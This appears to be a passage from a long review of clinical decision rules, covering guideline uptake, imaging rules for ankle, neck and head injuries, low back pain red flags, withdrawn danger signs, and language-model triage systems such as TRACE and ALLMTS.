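Grice, Lord and colleagues, in *Attributes of clinical guidelines and association with uptake*, found only nine studies that tested whether a recommendation's traits affected its use, and 119 that discussed the question without testing it. Concise and specific recommendations were used more, but the most important factor was whether a recommendation fitted current practice without requiring new skills or routines. Clinicians overwhelmingly said that guidelines should be flexible enough to suit individual patients, yet flexibility had no effect on use.

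That mismatch is a reason to be careful with surveys of what doctors want. In *What is the significance of guidelines in the primary care setting*, a survey of 3,098 German GPs, respondents considered it particularly important that guidelines be easy to implement and legally sound. These are two of the three properties, but doctors who want both may still ignore a guideline that has them.

None of these studies can show that ease causes compliance. Simple recommendations may also be less controversial, or may describe what most doctors already do. Grol and colleagues acknowledged this and called for trials that compare different types of recommendation. Gupta and Kastner (2021), in *The Guideline Language and Format Instrument (GLAFI)*, already advise guideline writers to avoid recommendations with many steps or conditions, arguing that complexity lowers adherence.

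### Rules for ankles, necks and heads

Doctors use the Ottawa Ankle Rules to decide when to X-ray an injured ankle or foot. A patient with pain in certain areas needs an X-ray if any of four places on the bone is tender or the patient cannot take a few steps. This is a single-sign trigger, but its purpose is to reduce testing. Perez (2011), in *The Canadian C-Spine Rule and CT-Head Rule Implementation Studies*, notes that doctors once X-rayed 95% of these patients, although at most 13% of the X-rays showed an important fracture.

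The same team later wrote the Canadian C-Spine Rule for neck injuries, which is harder to learn. A patient needs imaging if they have any of three high-risk factors, such as being 65 or older or having had a dangerous type of accident. If they have none, the doctor looks for any of five low-risk factors that make it safe to test the neck's movement, and the patient needs imaging if none is present. If at least one is present, the doctor asks the patient to turn their head, and they need imaging if they cannot turn it 45 degrees each way. The team's Canadian CT Head Rule lists seven signs, such as repeated vomiting, any one of which can justify a scan after a minor head injury.

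In *Awareness and use of five imaging decision rules for musculoskeletal injuries*, Kharel, Zadro and colleagues (2023) reviewed 39 studies and reported that all three rules catch at least 99% of important injuries. In the surveys they covered, 96% of emergency physicians called the ankle rules easy to learn and 89% called them easy to remember, compared with 74% and 60% for the neck rule. Canadian doctors also reported using the ankle rules more.

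This fits the theory so far, but the rules also differ in other ways. Brehaut, Stiell and colleagues point out in *HOW WIDELY USED IS THE CANADIAN C-SPINE RULE BY EMERGENCY PHYSICIANS* that the neck rule was newer and involved a higher-stakes decision. A missed neck fracture can paralyse a patient, which is worse than the limp that a missed ankle fracture can cause. Doctors may also rate the ankle rules as easy partly because they use them and so know them well.

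Comparing countries removes some of these problems, because a rule is no harder to learn in the United States than in Canada. The ankle-rule figures below come from Kharel and colleagues, and the others from *International survey of emergency physicians' awareness and use* (2008), which had 1,150 respondents in four countries and regions.

| Rule | Canadian doctors who knew it | Canadian doctors who used it | US doctors who knew it | US doctors who used it |
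|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa Ankle Rules | 99% | 82% | 96% | 31% |
| Canadian C-Spine Rule | 97% | 73% | 65% | 30% |
| Canadian CT Head Rule | 86% | 57% | 31% | 12% |

American doctors were no more likely to use the easy ankle rules than the harder neck rule. Among those who knew each rule, 46% used the neck rule and 32% used the ankle rules. Use differed more between countries than between rules. Nearly all doctors in both countries had heard of the ankle rules, but Canadians were more than twice as likely to use them.

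Fear of being sued may explain some of the American figure, but not the whole pattern. Unlike a referral trigger, the ankle rules can lead a doctor to leave out a test, so a doctor worried about lawsuits has a reason to ignore them. But in the 2001 survey by Graham, Stiell and colleagues, *Awareness and use of the Ottawa ankle and knee rules*, French and Spanish doctors also reported low use, with fewer than a third using the rules frequently, compared with more than 70% in Canada and the UK. Kharel and colleagues report that only 17% of doctors in that survey thought decision rules made a lawsuit more likely.

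The Ottawa Knee Rule fits the theory even less well. It comes from the same team, has only five signs and catches 98.5% of fractures. Yet only 17% of Canadian doctors and 10% of British doctors said they used it regularly, compared with 82% and 73% for the ankle rules. It was a few years newer, and fewer doctors had heard of it. In an earlier survey, 84% of physicians said they were willing to use it, so difficulty probably didn't hold them back.

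Doctors can also choose between two rules for the same neck injuries, and the easier one has no clear lead in use. The American NEXUS criteria are a plain list of five signs. The Relias Media commentary *ED Standards For Assessment of Cervical Spine Injury Compared* describes complexity as the Canadian rule's only apparent problem in comparison. In studies of patients' notes, the median share of cases with signs that doctors had used a rule was 77% for NEXUS and 71% for the Canadian rule. In surveys, 7% of doctors reported using NEXUS regularly, compared with 56% for the Canadian rule, but the NEXUS figure comes from a single survey designed to study the Canadian rules.

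Doctors may not know even the easiest rule as well as they seem to. Perez cites figures showing that 90% of Canadian emergency physicians said they used the ankle rules, but only 42% based their decisions mainly on them and only 31% could recall every part. JUCM, an urgent care journal, describes a similar gap among 74 doctors in Riyadh, where 70.3% said they used the rules and 36.5% applied them consistently.

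### One strategy, two results

Trials avoid relying on doctors' own reports of what they do. In *Multicentre trial to introduce the Ottawa ankle rules*, researchers taught the rules to more than 200 doctors at eight Canadian hospitals. Ankle X-rays fell significantly at all eight between the 12 months before the teaching and the 12 months after it. Perez reports that some attempts to introduce the same rules elsewhere did not change X-ray rates.

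The neck rule had a stronger test. Stiell, Clement and colleagues (2009), in *Implementation of the Canadian C-Spine Rule*, randomly chose six of twelve Canadian hospitals to adopt it. Doctors there agreed to a policy of following the rule, attended a one-hour teaching session and received pocket cards. They also had to tick the rule's criteria on the imaging request form, or give a reason for overriding it, before radiology would process the request. Imaging fell from 61.7% to 53.3% of patients at these hospitals and rose from 52.8% to 58.9% at the other six. Doctors missed no important neck injuries.

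The rule's complexity seems to have made it harder to use. Doctors filled in the rule section for only 86% of the patients they sent for imaging, and they interpreted the rule correctly in 83% of the completed sections. In the earlier trials, compliance was 95% for the ankle rules and 93% for the knee rule. One of the most common mistakes was deciding that there had been a dangerous accident when there had not. Stiell and colleagues suggest that the rule's complexity may explain the errors, but doctors' wish to order the scan anyway may also explain them.

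The team also introduced the CT Head Rule at the same twelve hospitals with the same strategy, which allows the two rules to be compared. Each hospital adopted one rule and served as a control for the other. This time the strategy failed to reduce head scans, which rose by 21% at the hospitals that adopted the rule and by 10% at the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

Perez used surveys of the doctors at these hospitals to look for the reason. Doctors' views on how easy it was to manage patients without imaging did not predict their intentions or behaviour for either rule. Their own opinion of the practice and what they thought colleagues expected did predict their intentions, with colleagues' expectations mattering more for head scans. But these beliefs did not change measurably when the hospitals introduced the rules, so they can't explain why one attempt worked and the other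 didn't. The surveys were also small, with 122 doctors answering the first neck survey and 101 the first head survey, and many doctors had strong intentions from the start. The results count against ease as the main explanation, but not decisively.

### Endorsement, mandates and imitation

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described three pressures that make organisations in the same field more alike. Coercive pressure comes from governments and others on whom an organisation depends. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members train together and share standards. Mimetic pressure leads managers who are unsure what works to copy organisations that seem successful or legitimate. Each could explain why hospitals adopt a triage rule, regardless of how easy the rule is.

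| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Ease | Among equally accurate rules with equal support, the easier one spreads further, in every country |
| Professional endorsement | Uptake follows the influence of whoever backs the rule, and a hard rule with strong backing does well |
| Legal or payment mandate | Uptake jumps when the mandate begins and stops at the border |
| Imitation | Hospitals follow neighbours and prestigious peers, and late adopters rarely check whether the rule suits them |

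Of the other influences on adoption, mandates are the simplest to separate from ease of use. New York's sepsis protocols and the SEP-1 measure are complicated, but hospitals across a whole state or country adopted them because a regulator or payer attached consequences, so a rule can be adopted without being easy to use. Hospitals can also adopt a rule without a mandate, as they were doing with NEWS years before the NHS told them to.

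The survey figures by country fit the idea that endorsement drives adoption better than the idea that ease does. The Ottawa and Canadian rules were used most in Canada, where emergency physicians knew the researchers and many had worked at hospitals that tested the rules. NEWS also fits, because it is harder to learn than a list of single signs but was backed by a royal college. However, Grilli and Lomas included only guidelines that official organisations had endorsed, and the Dutch recommendations all came from one college. These studies can't test how much endorsement matters, because all their recommendations had it.

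Endorsement and imitation are much harder to tell apart. A hospital that adopted NEWS in 2014 may have trusted the Royal College of Physicians or copied a nearby hospital. It may also have wanted nurses who moved between the two hospitals to find the same chart, which is a sensible reason to copy. In one survey covered by Kharel and colleagues, half of the respondents agreed to adopt the CT Head Rule if colleagues were using it and happy with it. This shows that individual clinicians look to each other, but hospitals may decide differently.

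The 44 sets of single-sign criteria in the Portsmouth study varied widely, whereas they should have been similar if hospitals had simply copied each other's rules. Hospitals seem to have copied the idea of a list of calling criteria and then chosen their own limits. The variation also fits the simpler explanation that such lists are easy for a local committee to write.

Adoption dates could help to show whether hospitals choose simple rules because they are easy or because other hospitals use them. The sociologists Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker (1983) studied when American cities adopted civil service reforms. Where states did not require the reforms, a city's characteristics predicted early adoption but not late adoption, which suggests that the later cities were following what had become normal. A similar study of triage rules would compare hospitals that adopted them early with those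 that adopted them late. Hospitals with high staff turnover and small training budgets should favour simple rules in both groups if ease matters throughout, but only in the early group if imitation takes over.

### Adoption by a hospital and use at the bedside

Most of the evidence above concerns what clinicians do once a recommendation exists. A ministry or hospital board decides whether to adopt a rule in the first place. It has to pay for training, print charts and answer for the results, and its members may never apply the rule themselves. It could choose a rule because it is cheap to teach, even if nurses follow easy rules about as often as hard ones.

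Official adoption of a rule often doesn't match its use by clinicians. The health ministries of Namibia, Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda all adopted IMCI, yet staff there left out part of the danger-sign check for most children. In some places, by contrast, individual doctors learned the ankle rules from journals and colleagues before their hospitals had any policy on them.

The neck trial shows how an institution can get doctors to use the harder rule. After the trial year, the researchers removed the special request forms and the other measures and tracked imaging for another year without telling the hospitals. Imaging stayed at 53.1% where doctors had adopted the rule and rose to 61.7% elsewhere. The policy and compulsory form had apparently created a habit that lasted without them, even though doctors had often misread the rule.

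The compliance studies may also underestimate how much ease matters to institutions. They include only published recommendations, and the committees may have already rejected anything too hard to teach. If so, the remaining recommendations would all be fairly easy, and differences in ease among them would predict little about compliance, even if ease had determined which ones were published.

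## Why some red flags outlast their evidence and how others are withdrawn

A sign can stay on an official list for decades, even after researchers find that it predicts very little. The red flags for low back pain are a well-documented example. Under guidelines for the condition, clinicians should look for signs of four main serious causes: cancer, spinal fracture, infection and cauda equina syndrome.

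### Forty-six flags in sixteen guidelines

In 2016 Arianne Verhagen and colleagues compared 16 back pain guidelines, 15 national and one European. Every guideline recommended screening for red flags, but together they listed 46 different ones. Nine of the 14 cancer flags each appeared in only one guideline. Seven guidelines listed older age as a red flag for fracture, with cut-offs ranging from 50 to over 70. None gave exact criteria for when a flag counted as present.

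Few of the guidelines gave evidence for their choice of red flags. Nine relied on earlier guidelines, one of which also used a consensus procedure, four cited nothing, and two gave references. Only the French guideline reported how accurate any of its flags were. Researchers had never measured the accuracy of 8 of the 14 cancer flags or 6 of the 11 fracture flags. Yet none of the guidelines listed a bruise or graze, one of the strongest known signs of a spinal fracture.

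The lists also flag most people with back pain. Henschke and colleagues (2009) followed 1,172 Australians for a year after they went to primary care with a new episode. About 80% had at least one flag, but fewer than 1% had a serious cause, usually a fracture, and nobody had cancer. Even if the flags caught every serious case, they gave more than 80 false alarms for each one, about twice as many as the invented ten-sign list described earlier.

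The flags are little better at distinguishing patients with serious disease from those without it when the patients are seen by specialists. OrthoBuzz (2018), a blog about orthopaedic research, describes a study by Premkumar and colleagues of more than 9,000 patients at a spine centre. Over 90% answered yes to at least one red-flag question, and 8% had a serious diagnosis. No single question identified more than 75% of the serious cases.

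The largest study so far confirms that serious causes of back pain are rare. Rhon, Parsons and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of non-spinal pathology and red flag diagnoses*, examined the records of 1,214,604 back pain patients in the US Military Health System. Within 90 days, 2.9% had a "red flag" diagnosis, but this category included urinary infections, kidney stones and endometriosis. Only 0.2% had a spinal fracture, 0.02% had cauda equina syndrome and about 0.01% had a spinal infection. The patients' average age was 35, so the figures would probably be higher in an ordinary clinic.

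### The few flags that predict disease

In *Red flags to screen for malignancy and fracture* (2013), Downie, Williams and colleagues used 14 studies to estimate how likely disease is when a flag is present. They assumed a starting risk of 0.5% for cancer and 1% for fracture in primary care patients, and 1.5% and 5% in hospital patients.

| Finding | Condition | Probability when present (95% confidence interval) |
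|---|---|---|
| Past cancer, in primary care | Cancer | 7% (3% to 16%) |
| Past cancer, in an emergency department | Cancer | 33% (22% to 46%) |
| Older age, weight loss, or no improvement after a month | Cancer | Below 3% for each |
| Older age | Fracture | 9% (3% to 25%) |
| Severe trauma | Fracture | 11% (8% to 16%) |
| Prolonged use of steroid drugs | Fracture | 33% (10% to 67%) |
| Bruise or graze | Fracture | 62% (49% to 74%) |

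The evidence for past cancer as a red flag comes largely from a study of 1,975 patients at an American walk-in clinic in the 1980s. Of the 38 who had had cancer before, 4 had a recurrence or a new cancer. Of the other 1,937, 9 had cancer. A past cancer therefore raised the risk from about 1 in 200 to about 1 in 10, but checking only for past cancer would have missed 9 of the 13 cases.

Verhagen, Downie and colleagues, in *Most red flags for malignancy in low back pain guidelines* (2017), found just one other cancer flag with good support, "strong clinical suspicion". This is a doctor's overall judgement, which is hard to teach and almost impossible to audit. Only one of the 16 guidelines listed it. The evidence for it rests on very few cancers, but guideline writers concerned mainly with prediction would probably have given it more attention than "rapid fatigue", for which the researchers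 could find neither an origin nor any accuracy data.

Newer reviews have reached similar conclusions. Cochrane's *Use of red flags to screen for vertebral fractures* (2023) again picked out older age, trauma, steroid use, and bruises or grazes, and judged most other fracture flags not useful. *Diagnostic Utility of Red Flags for Detecting Spinal Malignancies* (Notarangelo, Margelli and colleagues, 2025) found that a history of cancer was the most reliable flag for spinal malignancy. *Standardized Definition of Red Flags in Musculoskeletal Care* (Storari, Piai and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 14 guideline documents and found that the field still had no standard definition of a red flag.

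Recent guidance still includes red flags. Health Quality Ontario's *Placemat for Low Back Pain* (2025) tells clinicians to screen for them and document the result. The *Saudi Clinical Practice Guideline* (2026) reserves imaging for patients with red flags and those whose treatment might depend on the result. *Appropriateness of Lumbar Spine Magnetic Resonance Imaging Requests* (2026) turned three sets of British and American guidance into explicit rules, and under all three, one red flag was enough to justify a scan. The paper's short list of flags included suspected cancer and significant trauma but not older age or night pain.

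These documents also suggest that red flags are kept to limit scanning, not only to avoid blame. According to *Clinical care standards for the management of low back pain*, British, Canadian and Australian standards all advise against scanning the lower back unless the clinician suspects serious disease. The list of red flags defines when clinicians may make an exception, so deleting it might lead to more scans.

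### How a list grows

Many red flags begin with a single surprising case. Verhagen and colleagues traced red flags for cancer as far back as 1911, when Thomas Luke described three women with cancer of the spine. All three had pain at night, and two had previously had breast cancer. In 1996, a report on 14 patients with pelvic tumours suggested six warning signs, including malaise and loss of appetite. Reports like these show that people with cancer can have a sign, but not how many people without cancer also have it.

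Twelve of the 16 guidelines listed some form of pain at night or at rest as a red flag. But at one back pain clinic, 213 of 482 patients had night pain and none of them had a serious disease. In another study, of 638 people who had MRI scans, night pain had a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 47% for cancer, so patients with night pain were slightly less likely to have cancer than patients without it. However, only five people in that study had cancer.

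Once a sign is on one list, other committees copy it, and the nine guidelines that relied on earlier ones are direct evidence. It is less clear how a sign gets from a case report onto the first list. Verhagen and colleagues describe Luke's paper only as a possible origin of two flags.

Nobody blames a committee for needless referrals, though this is an inference from studies of defensive medicine, which support a similar claim about individual clinicians.

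The last step, that deleting a sign exposes whoever deletes it to legal challenge, is also an inference. Suppose a committee removes night pain from its list, and a year later a woman whose only flag was night pain learns that her doctor missed a cancer. Her lawyer can find the old list and ask why the committee changed it, so a cautious committee would leave the sign in place.

The guideline comparisons show that weak flags stay on lists, but not why. Committee members may not know the accuracy studies, or they may think them too small to justify a change. Many flags have no accuracy data, and an untested flag could still be useful.

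It is harder to prove that the lists have grown than that they are long. *Red flags for the early detection of spinal infection* cites a 2007 count of 163 possible flags, 119 from the patient's history and 44 from the examination. The 2016 comparison had only 46, but it grouped similar flags together and covered only those that guidelines recommended. Clearly, few flags have been removed. A doctor who wrote about back pain flags in 2013 returned to the subject in *Revisiting the “Red Flags” in Acute Low Back Pain* (2025) and found that the approach "has not significantly changed".

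Weighted scores can also outlast their evidence. In *Clinical decision rules are ruining medicine*, the emergency physician Morgenstern (2023) describes using a score that gave an exact-looking number for the risk of HIV after a needle injury, then discovering that its only traceable source did not explain how it was derived.

### Scans, queues and ignored alarms

If clinicians had scanned every flagged patient in the Australian cohort, they would have scanned about 800 of every 1,000 patients. At half an hour each, that would have taken 400 hours of scanner time to find fewer than ten serious cases, while other patients waited. In practice, clinicians scan far fewer people. *Low Back Pain in the Emergency Department* (Galliker, Scherer and colleagues, 2019) cites figures in which the share of back pain patients given a CT or MRI scan rose from 7.4% in 1995 to 11.4% in 2015.

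Clinicians also order unneeded scans for patients who have no red flags. A review of 31 studies with 1.2 million patients, described in *When Is Imaging Appropriate for a Patient With Low Back Pain?*, judged 34% of lower-back imaging inappropriate because the patient had no sign of serious disease. The same review found that 65.6% of patients who did have flags did not get appropriate imaging, so clinicians often ignore the rule whether or not a flag is present.

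An unneeded scan can lead to further care. Among people without back pain, Brinjikji and colleagues (2015) found worn discs on the scans of 37% of 20-year-olds and 96% of 80-year-olds. A clinician who sees such a disc in someone with pain may wrongly treat it as the cause. In a trial by Jarvik and colleagues (2003), 380 patients had either an X-ray or a quick MRI scan. Disability after a year was about the same in both groups, but ten patients in the MRI group had back surgery, compared with four in the X-ray group. The difference in surgery could be due to chance.

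False alarms can also cause alarm fatigue, in which staff respond less as these alarms mount. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at an American children's hospital and found that 99% of patient-monitor alarms on the ward and 87% in intensive care needed no action. Nurses responded more slowly when they had heard more of these non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours. Ancker and colleagues (2017) found a similar effect with computer reminders in primary care. For each extra reminder during a visit, clinicians were about 30% less likely to accept one.

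Neither study covered red flags, which clinicians look for deliberately and encounter less often than monitor alarms. But clinicians are unlikely to keep paying attention to a flag that four in five patients have. The low rate of scanning among flagged patients fits this explanation, though clinicians may also be sensibly discounting weak flags.

Clinicians who discount weak flags may come to discount the strong ones as well. *The use of red flags during the referral chain* reconstructed the care of 389 Dutch patients who had surgery for cancer that had spread to the spine. On average, clinicians recorded 33.3% of the flags in the national guideline as present and 3.6% as absent, and did not mention the other 63.1%. Patients with more recorded flags did not reach a spine surgeon's clinic any sooner. Their diagnosis took longer, perhaps because patients who wait longer develop more signs.

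### The case against screening for flags

Cook and colleagues (2018), in *Red flag screening for low back pain*, argued that screening for red flags is not good practice, for four reasons:

1. Clinicians do not really screen for flags. They manage whatever they find.
2. Red-flag symptoms make the rest of the clinical findings less useful. If night pain alone leads to a scan, for example, a normal examination changes nothing.
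3. The absence of a flag does little to rule out disease.
4. Guidelines do not set out a process that helps clinicians decide what to do.

The second reason is an objection to all noncompensatory rules, which don't let reassuring findings offset a flag. The objection is weaker when the flag is stronger. A normal knee reflex, for example, shouldn't offset new saddle numbness. The third reason has the best support. In the American walk-in clinic, learning that a patient had never had cancer lowered the estimated risk of cancer only from 0.66% to 0.46%, and six of the 13 patients with cancer had no specific sign.

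Defenders of red flags can accept this and still use them to raise suspicion. Notarangelo and colleagues concluded that cancer flags work better for ruling disease in than ruling it out, and they and others recommend combining flags. In the spine-centre study, a past cancer multiplied the odds of spinal cancer by 7.25, or by 10.25 when the patient also had unexplained weight loss. If the same figures held in primary care, a starting risk of 0.5% would rise to 3.5% with a past cancer alone and to 4.9% with both flags.

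The most dramatic result for combinations was in the Australian cohort, where patients with at least three of four features (being female, being over 70, severe trauma and prolonged steroid use) had a 90% probability of fracture. But so few patients had three or more that the confidence interval ran from 34% to 99%. Combinations also miss cases. A model that used past cancer and a blood test for inflammation missed 6 of the 13 cancers at the walk-in clinic.

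Another approach is watchful waiting, in which the clinician treats the pain and checks after a few weeks whether the patient is recovering. Cook and colleagues proposed this, and Notarangelo and colleagues consider it reasonable for patients with only weaker flags. In the five single-patient reports that Verhagen and colleagues reviewed, worsening pain within two to six weeks finally prompted tests. None of those patients had a flag that warranted referral at the first visit, so a longer list of flags would not have helped them, but a planned second appointment might have.

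Waiting is unsafe when a few hours matter, as with cauda equina syndrome. For other patients, clinicians can make waiting safer with safety-net advice, which tells the patient what changes to watch for and where to go if one appears. This costs almost nothing, but it depends on the patient recognising the change and acting on it. Patients who already have a strong flag still need referral. An osteopath told a patient with numbness to call 999 if she got worse, and later admitted a breach of duty.

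All three alternatives are harder to teach and audit than a list. In the Australian Physiotherapy Association's *Low back pain diagnostic/prognostic research highlights* (2026), the researcher Rafael Zambelli Pinto recommends a tool that combines flags with the patient's age, other illnesses and progress over time. Pinto adds that researchers still need to test how such tools affect clinicians' behaviour and patients' health. Until they do, a ministry that wants to replace its list has no equally simple alternative to publish.

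### Treating chest indrawing at home

WHO withdrew a danger sign in 2014, when it stopped requiring hospital referral for most children with chest indrawing. By then, several trials had tested what happens when health workers do not follow the old rule.

Addo-Yobo and colleagues (2004) gave 1,702 children with chest indrawing, all in hospital in eight countries, either oral amoxicillin or injected penicillin. Treatment failed within 48 hours in 19% of each group, so the injections were apparently unnecessary. Hazir and colleagues (2008) then tested whether such children needed to be in hospital. They randomly assigned 2,037 children in Pakistan to amoxicillin at home or to hospital care that began with injections. By the sixth day, treatment had failed in 7.5% of the children at home and 8.6% of those in hospital. One child died in the home group and four died in the hospital group.

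In two later trials in Pakistan, children treated by community health workers did better than those who were referred. In the trial by Bari and colleagues (2011), treatment failed in 9% of children treated at home and 18% of those referred. In the trial by Soofi and colleagues (2012), the figures were 8% and 13%. Weaker drugs or delays in the referral groups may explain some of the difference, but families who cannot easily reach a hospital also face such delays outside trials.

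These trials gave WHO a direct measure of what happens to patients when nobody refers them, which accuracy studies of back pain flags cannot provide. WHO also had a replacement rule that was just as easy to teach and check, because a health worker who sees chest indrawing now gives amoxicillin instead of a referral letter. Because WHO made the change, a nurse who sends such a child home is still following the chart.

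WHO's *Exploratory meeting to review new evidence for Integrated Management of Childhood Illness* explains that the change was meant to increase access to pneumonia treatment and applied only where HIV was uncommon. The other danger signs still required referral.

WHO held that meeting in September 2018 because new data had raised doubts. Deaths were high among children in Kenyan hospitals with chest indrawing, mild to moderate pallor or very low weight for their age, and some researchers worried that such children needed hospital care after all. The data covered only children already admitted to hospital, who were probably sicker than most children with chest indrawing. WHO has since reaffirmed home treatment for children with no danger sign. Even after withdrawing the sign, WHO had to defend that decision when new evidence appeared.

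### NICE and suicide risk scales

In September 2022, NICE told clinicians in England not to use risk scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who should get treatment. It also advised against sorting patients into low, medium and high risk for these purposes. It recommended that clinicians instead assess each person's needs and how to keep that person safe.

Scales for predicting suicide and self-harm had performed poorly for years. Large and colleagues (2016) pooled studies of psychiatric patients and found that about 5% of those rated high-risk died by suicide over an average of five years. Nearly half of the suicides were among patients rated lower-risk. Quinlivan and colleagues (2017) tested several scales on people who came to English hospitals after self-harm, and none predicted repeat self-harm better than the clinician's or the patient's own estimate.

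Most of these scales are compensatory scores. Like red flags, they spread partly because they are quick to complete and leave a record that the clinician considered the risk. Errors with back pain flags mostly send healthy people for scans. But if a suicide scale labels someone low-risk, a service can turn that person away, and if the person dies, the family can point to the form. The harm from the scales was therefore visible in a way that the harm from red flags is not, which probably made it easier for NICE to oppose the scales.

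NICE also had a replacement that any trained clinician could offer, and its advice protects a clinician who leaves the form blank. But many services had evidently not followed NICE's 2011 warning against using scales for prediction by the time the 2022 guideline broadened it. Graney and colleagues (2020) collected 156 risk assessment tools from 85 NHS mental health organisations across the UK.

A rule that no organisation has made compulsory can be dropped more easily, because no committee has to vote to remove it. The San Francisco Syncope Rule, for people who have fainted, caught 96% to 98% of serious outcomes in its first studies. Morgenstern reports that the figure was closer to 90% in three later tests and 74% in another, and that doctors then stopped using the rule.

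Back pain flags are harder to withdraw, because guidelines and quality standards require them and the diseases they are meant to detect are rare. In Hazir's trial, treatment failed in about 8% of the children, giving the researchers more than 160 failures to compare. If 0.5% of patients with back pain have cancer, a trial of the same size would include about ten patients with cancer, far too few to show whether dropping a flag delays the diagnosis.

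## Explicit rules in AI triage systems

Developers now build triage tools from large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In one design, the model rates the urgency of a case directly from the patient's message. In another, the model only converts the message into a list of standard symptoms, and ordinary software applies written rules to that list.

Suppose a woman eight months pregnant writes "bachcha move nahi kar raha", a mix of Hindi and English meaning that her baby is not moving. Under the first design, the model outputs "emergency", perhaps with a paragraph of reasons. Under the second, it outputs "reduced fetal movement", and the software then looks up her stage of pregnancy and applies a rule that classes this symptom as an emergency in the second and third trimesters but not in the first.

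### Noora Health's 231 rules

Noora Health, a non-profit organisation that trains families in Indian hospitals to care for mothers and newborns, has used both designs. Its nurses answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month on WhatsApp. Its first system gave a language model a flat list of danger signs and asked whether each message was an emergency. In June 2026 Noora replaced it with TRACE, which Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India*, describe. TRACE handles each message in three steps:

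1. A language model translates the message into English from any of seven languages.
2. The model matches the message to a vocabulary of 184 symptoms, which clinicians compiled from 745 phrases that patients use. It also notes any context, such as a baby's age.
3. A rule engine checks the symptoms against 231 rules, along with the patient's stored profile and care programme, and flags the message if it finds an emergency.

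A nurse sees the flag and makes the final decision. Of the 231 rules, 141 need only one sign, such as a seizure, which is an emergency in any patient. The other 90 require a second symptom or a particular context. During pregnancy, burning urination is an emergency only with fever, and leg pain only with swelling and redness.

Jagga and colleagues tested four versions of the system on 427 messages, using the same language model each time. Noora's clinicians had judged 147 of them to be emergencies. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

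| System | Emergencies found | Emergencies missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with the danger-sign list | 83 | 64 | 44 |
| Model with the written rules in its instructions | 123 | 24 | 87 |
| TRACE, without inferring context from messages | 119 | 28 | 71 |
| TRACE | 119 | 28 | 73 |

TRACE had a sensitivity of 0.810, compared with 0.565 for the danger-sign list. It found 36 more emergencies and raised 29 more false alarms.

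Most of this gain came from the rules' content. The model that had the rules in its instructions, without a separate rule engine, reached 0.837, and the difference between that and TRACE could be due to chance. The engine's main benefit is therefore that staff can inspect its decisions. It makes each message about one and a half times as expensive to process, but that adds less than $20 a month for 50,000 messages.

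The test somewhat favours the rules, because the clinicians labelled the messages using Noora's own protocol, which the rules spell out but the danger-sign list does not. Two clinicians labelled every message and agreed on 83% of them, and the senior clinician decided the rest. Some of TRACE's errors may therefore be cases where clinicians would also disagree.

### Tracing an error to its owner

TRACE missed a message saying that a pregnant woman's blood pressure had risen to 167. The record shows that the model correctly extracted "severe hypertension" and inferred that she was pregnant. But the rule for severe hypertension covered only women in Noora's high-risk pregnancy programme, and she was enrolled in its general health programme. Because the rule was at fault, it was the clinicians' job to extend it to all pregnant women.

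The machine-learning team was responsible for another error. A woman asked what to do about swelling on her unborn baby's lungs, and the model extracted "breathing difficulty" as her own symptom. The rule worked correctly but raised a false alarm because the extracted symptom was wrong.

Under the old system, staff had to read the model's reasoning one message at a time to find out what had gone wrong. Any change to the instructions could affect unrelated messages, so staff had to repeat the whole evaluation. With TRACE, clinicians have added 48 rules themselves since June.

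A new rule that flags more messages won't make TRACE miss an emergency it used to catch, but it can add false alarms. So Jagga and colleagues are only partly right that clinicians can add rules without making the system worse and without a new evaluation. A clinician who writes a rule after a missed emergency is thinking of that case, not of the harmless messages the rule will also match. Lists of back pain flags may have grown in much the same way. Noora is better protected against this than most guideline committees because its nurses can mark false alarms. When one existing rule flagged a harmless case of prolonged bleeding after a birth, the clinicians narrowed the rule.

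### Missed emergencies after launch

By the time of the paper, TRACE had triaged 152,421 messages and flagged 28,535 (18.7%). Nurses marked 17.8% of the flags as false alarms, whereas clinicians in the test had judged 38% to be false alarms. The rate may be lower in daily use because the messages are different, or because busy nurses leave many false alarms unmarked.

The evidence on missed emergencies is weaker, because it includes only the misses that nurses notice and report. Nurses did not report more misses than before, but the paper gives no number. In the test, TRACE missed fewer than half as many emergencies as the old system, so a reliable count of misses should have fallen sharply. If TRACE finds 81% of emergencies in daily use, as it did in the test, it has left roughly 4,000 to 5,500 unflagged. Nurses still answer those messages and may spot the danger. Clinicians could measure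 the true miss rate by reviewing a random sample of unflagged messages.

### A telephone guideline run by a language model

A rule-based system can also use rules that nurses already follow. *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on 314 commercial guidelines for telephone triage. All five authors work for Vstorm, a Polish company that develops software for the guidelines' owner, and the owner's staff wrote the test cases.

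The model reads a nurse's note of the call, picks a guideline and answers its yes-or-no questions. Each question belongs to a level of care, from calling an ambulance down to care at home. The software chooses the most urgent level with a "yes" answer, so the guideline works like a long fast-and-frugal tree.

ALLMTS chose the right triage level in 95% of 566 invented cases, compared with 47% for the same model on its own. The model alone overestimated the urgency of 44% of the cases, while ALLMTS did so for 2%. As with TRACE, most of the gain came from the text of the rules. The model alone chose the right level in 90% of cases when the researchers pasted the selected guideline into its instructions.

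These results are weak evidence of how the system would perform on other patients. The owner's staff built each case to test one question in one guideline, so a system that follows the guideline has a large advantage. On two outside sets of cases, accuracy was only 41% and 58%. Clinical experts thought those cases lacked details the guidelines use. A nurse would have asked the caller for them, but ALLMTS treats anything the note doesn't mention as absent.

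### How ChatGPT Health handled reassuring signs

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. It uses the first design, in which the model itself advises the patient how soon to seek care. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it within days for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 scenarios, each with and without findings such as test results and vital signs. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether the message contained a remark that might sway the advice, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. This gave 960 responses. For each, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four lettered options, ranging from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately.

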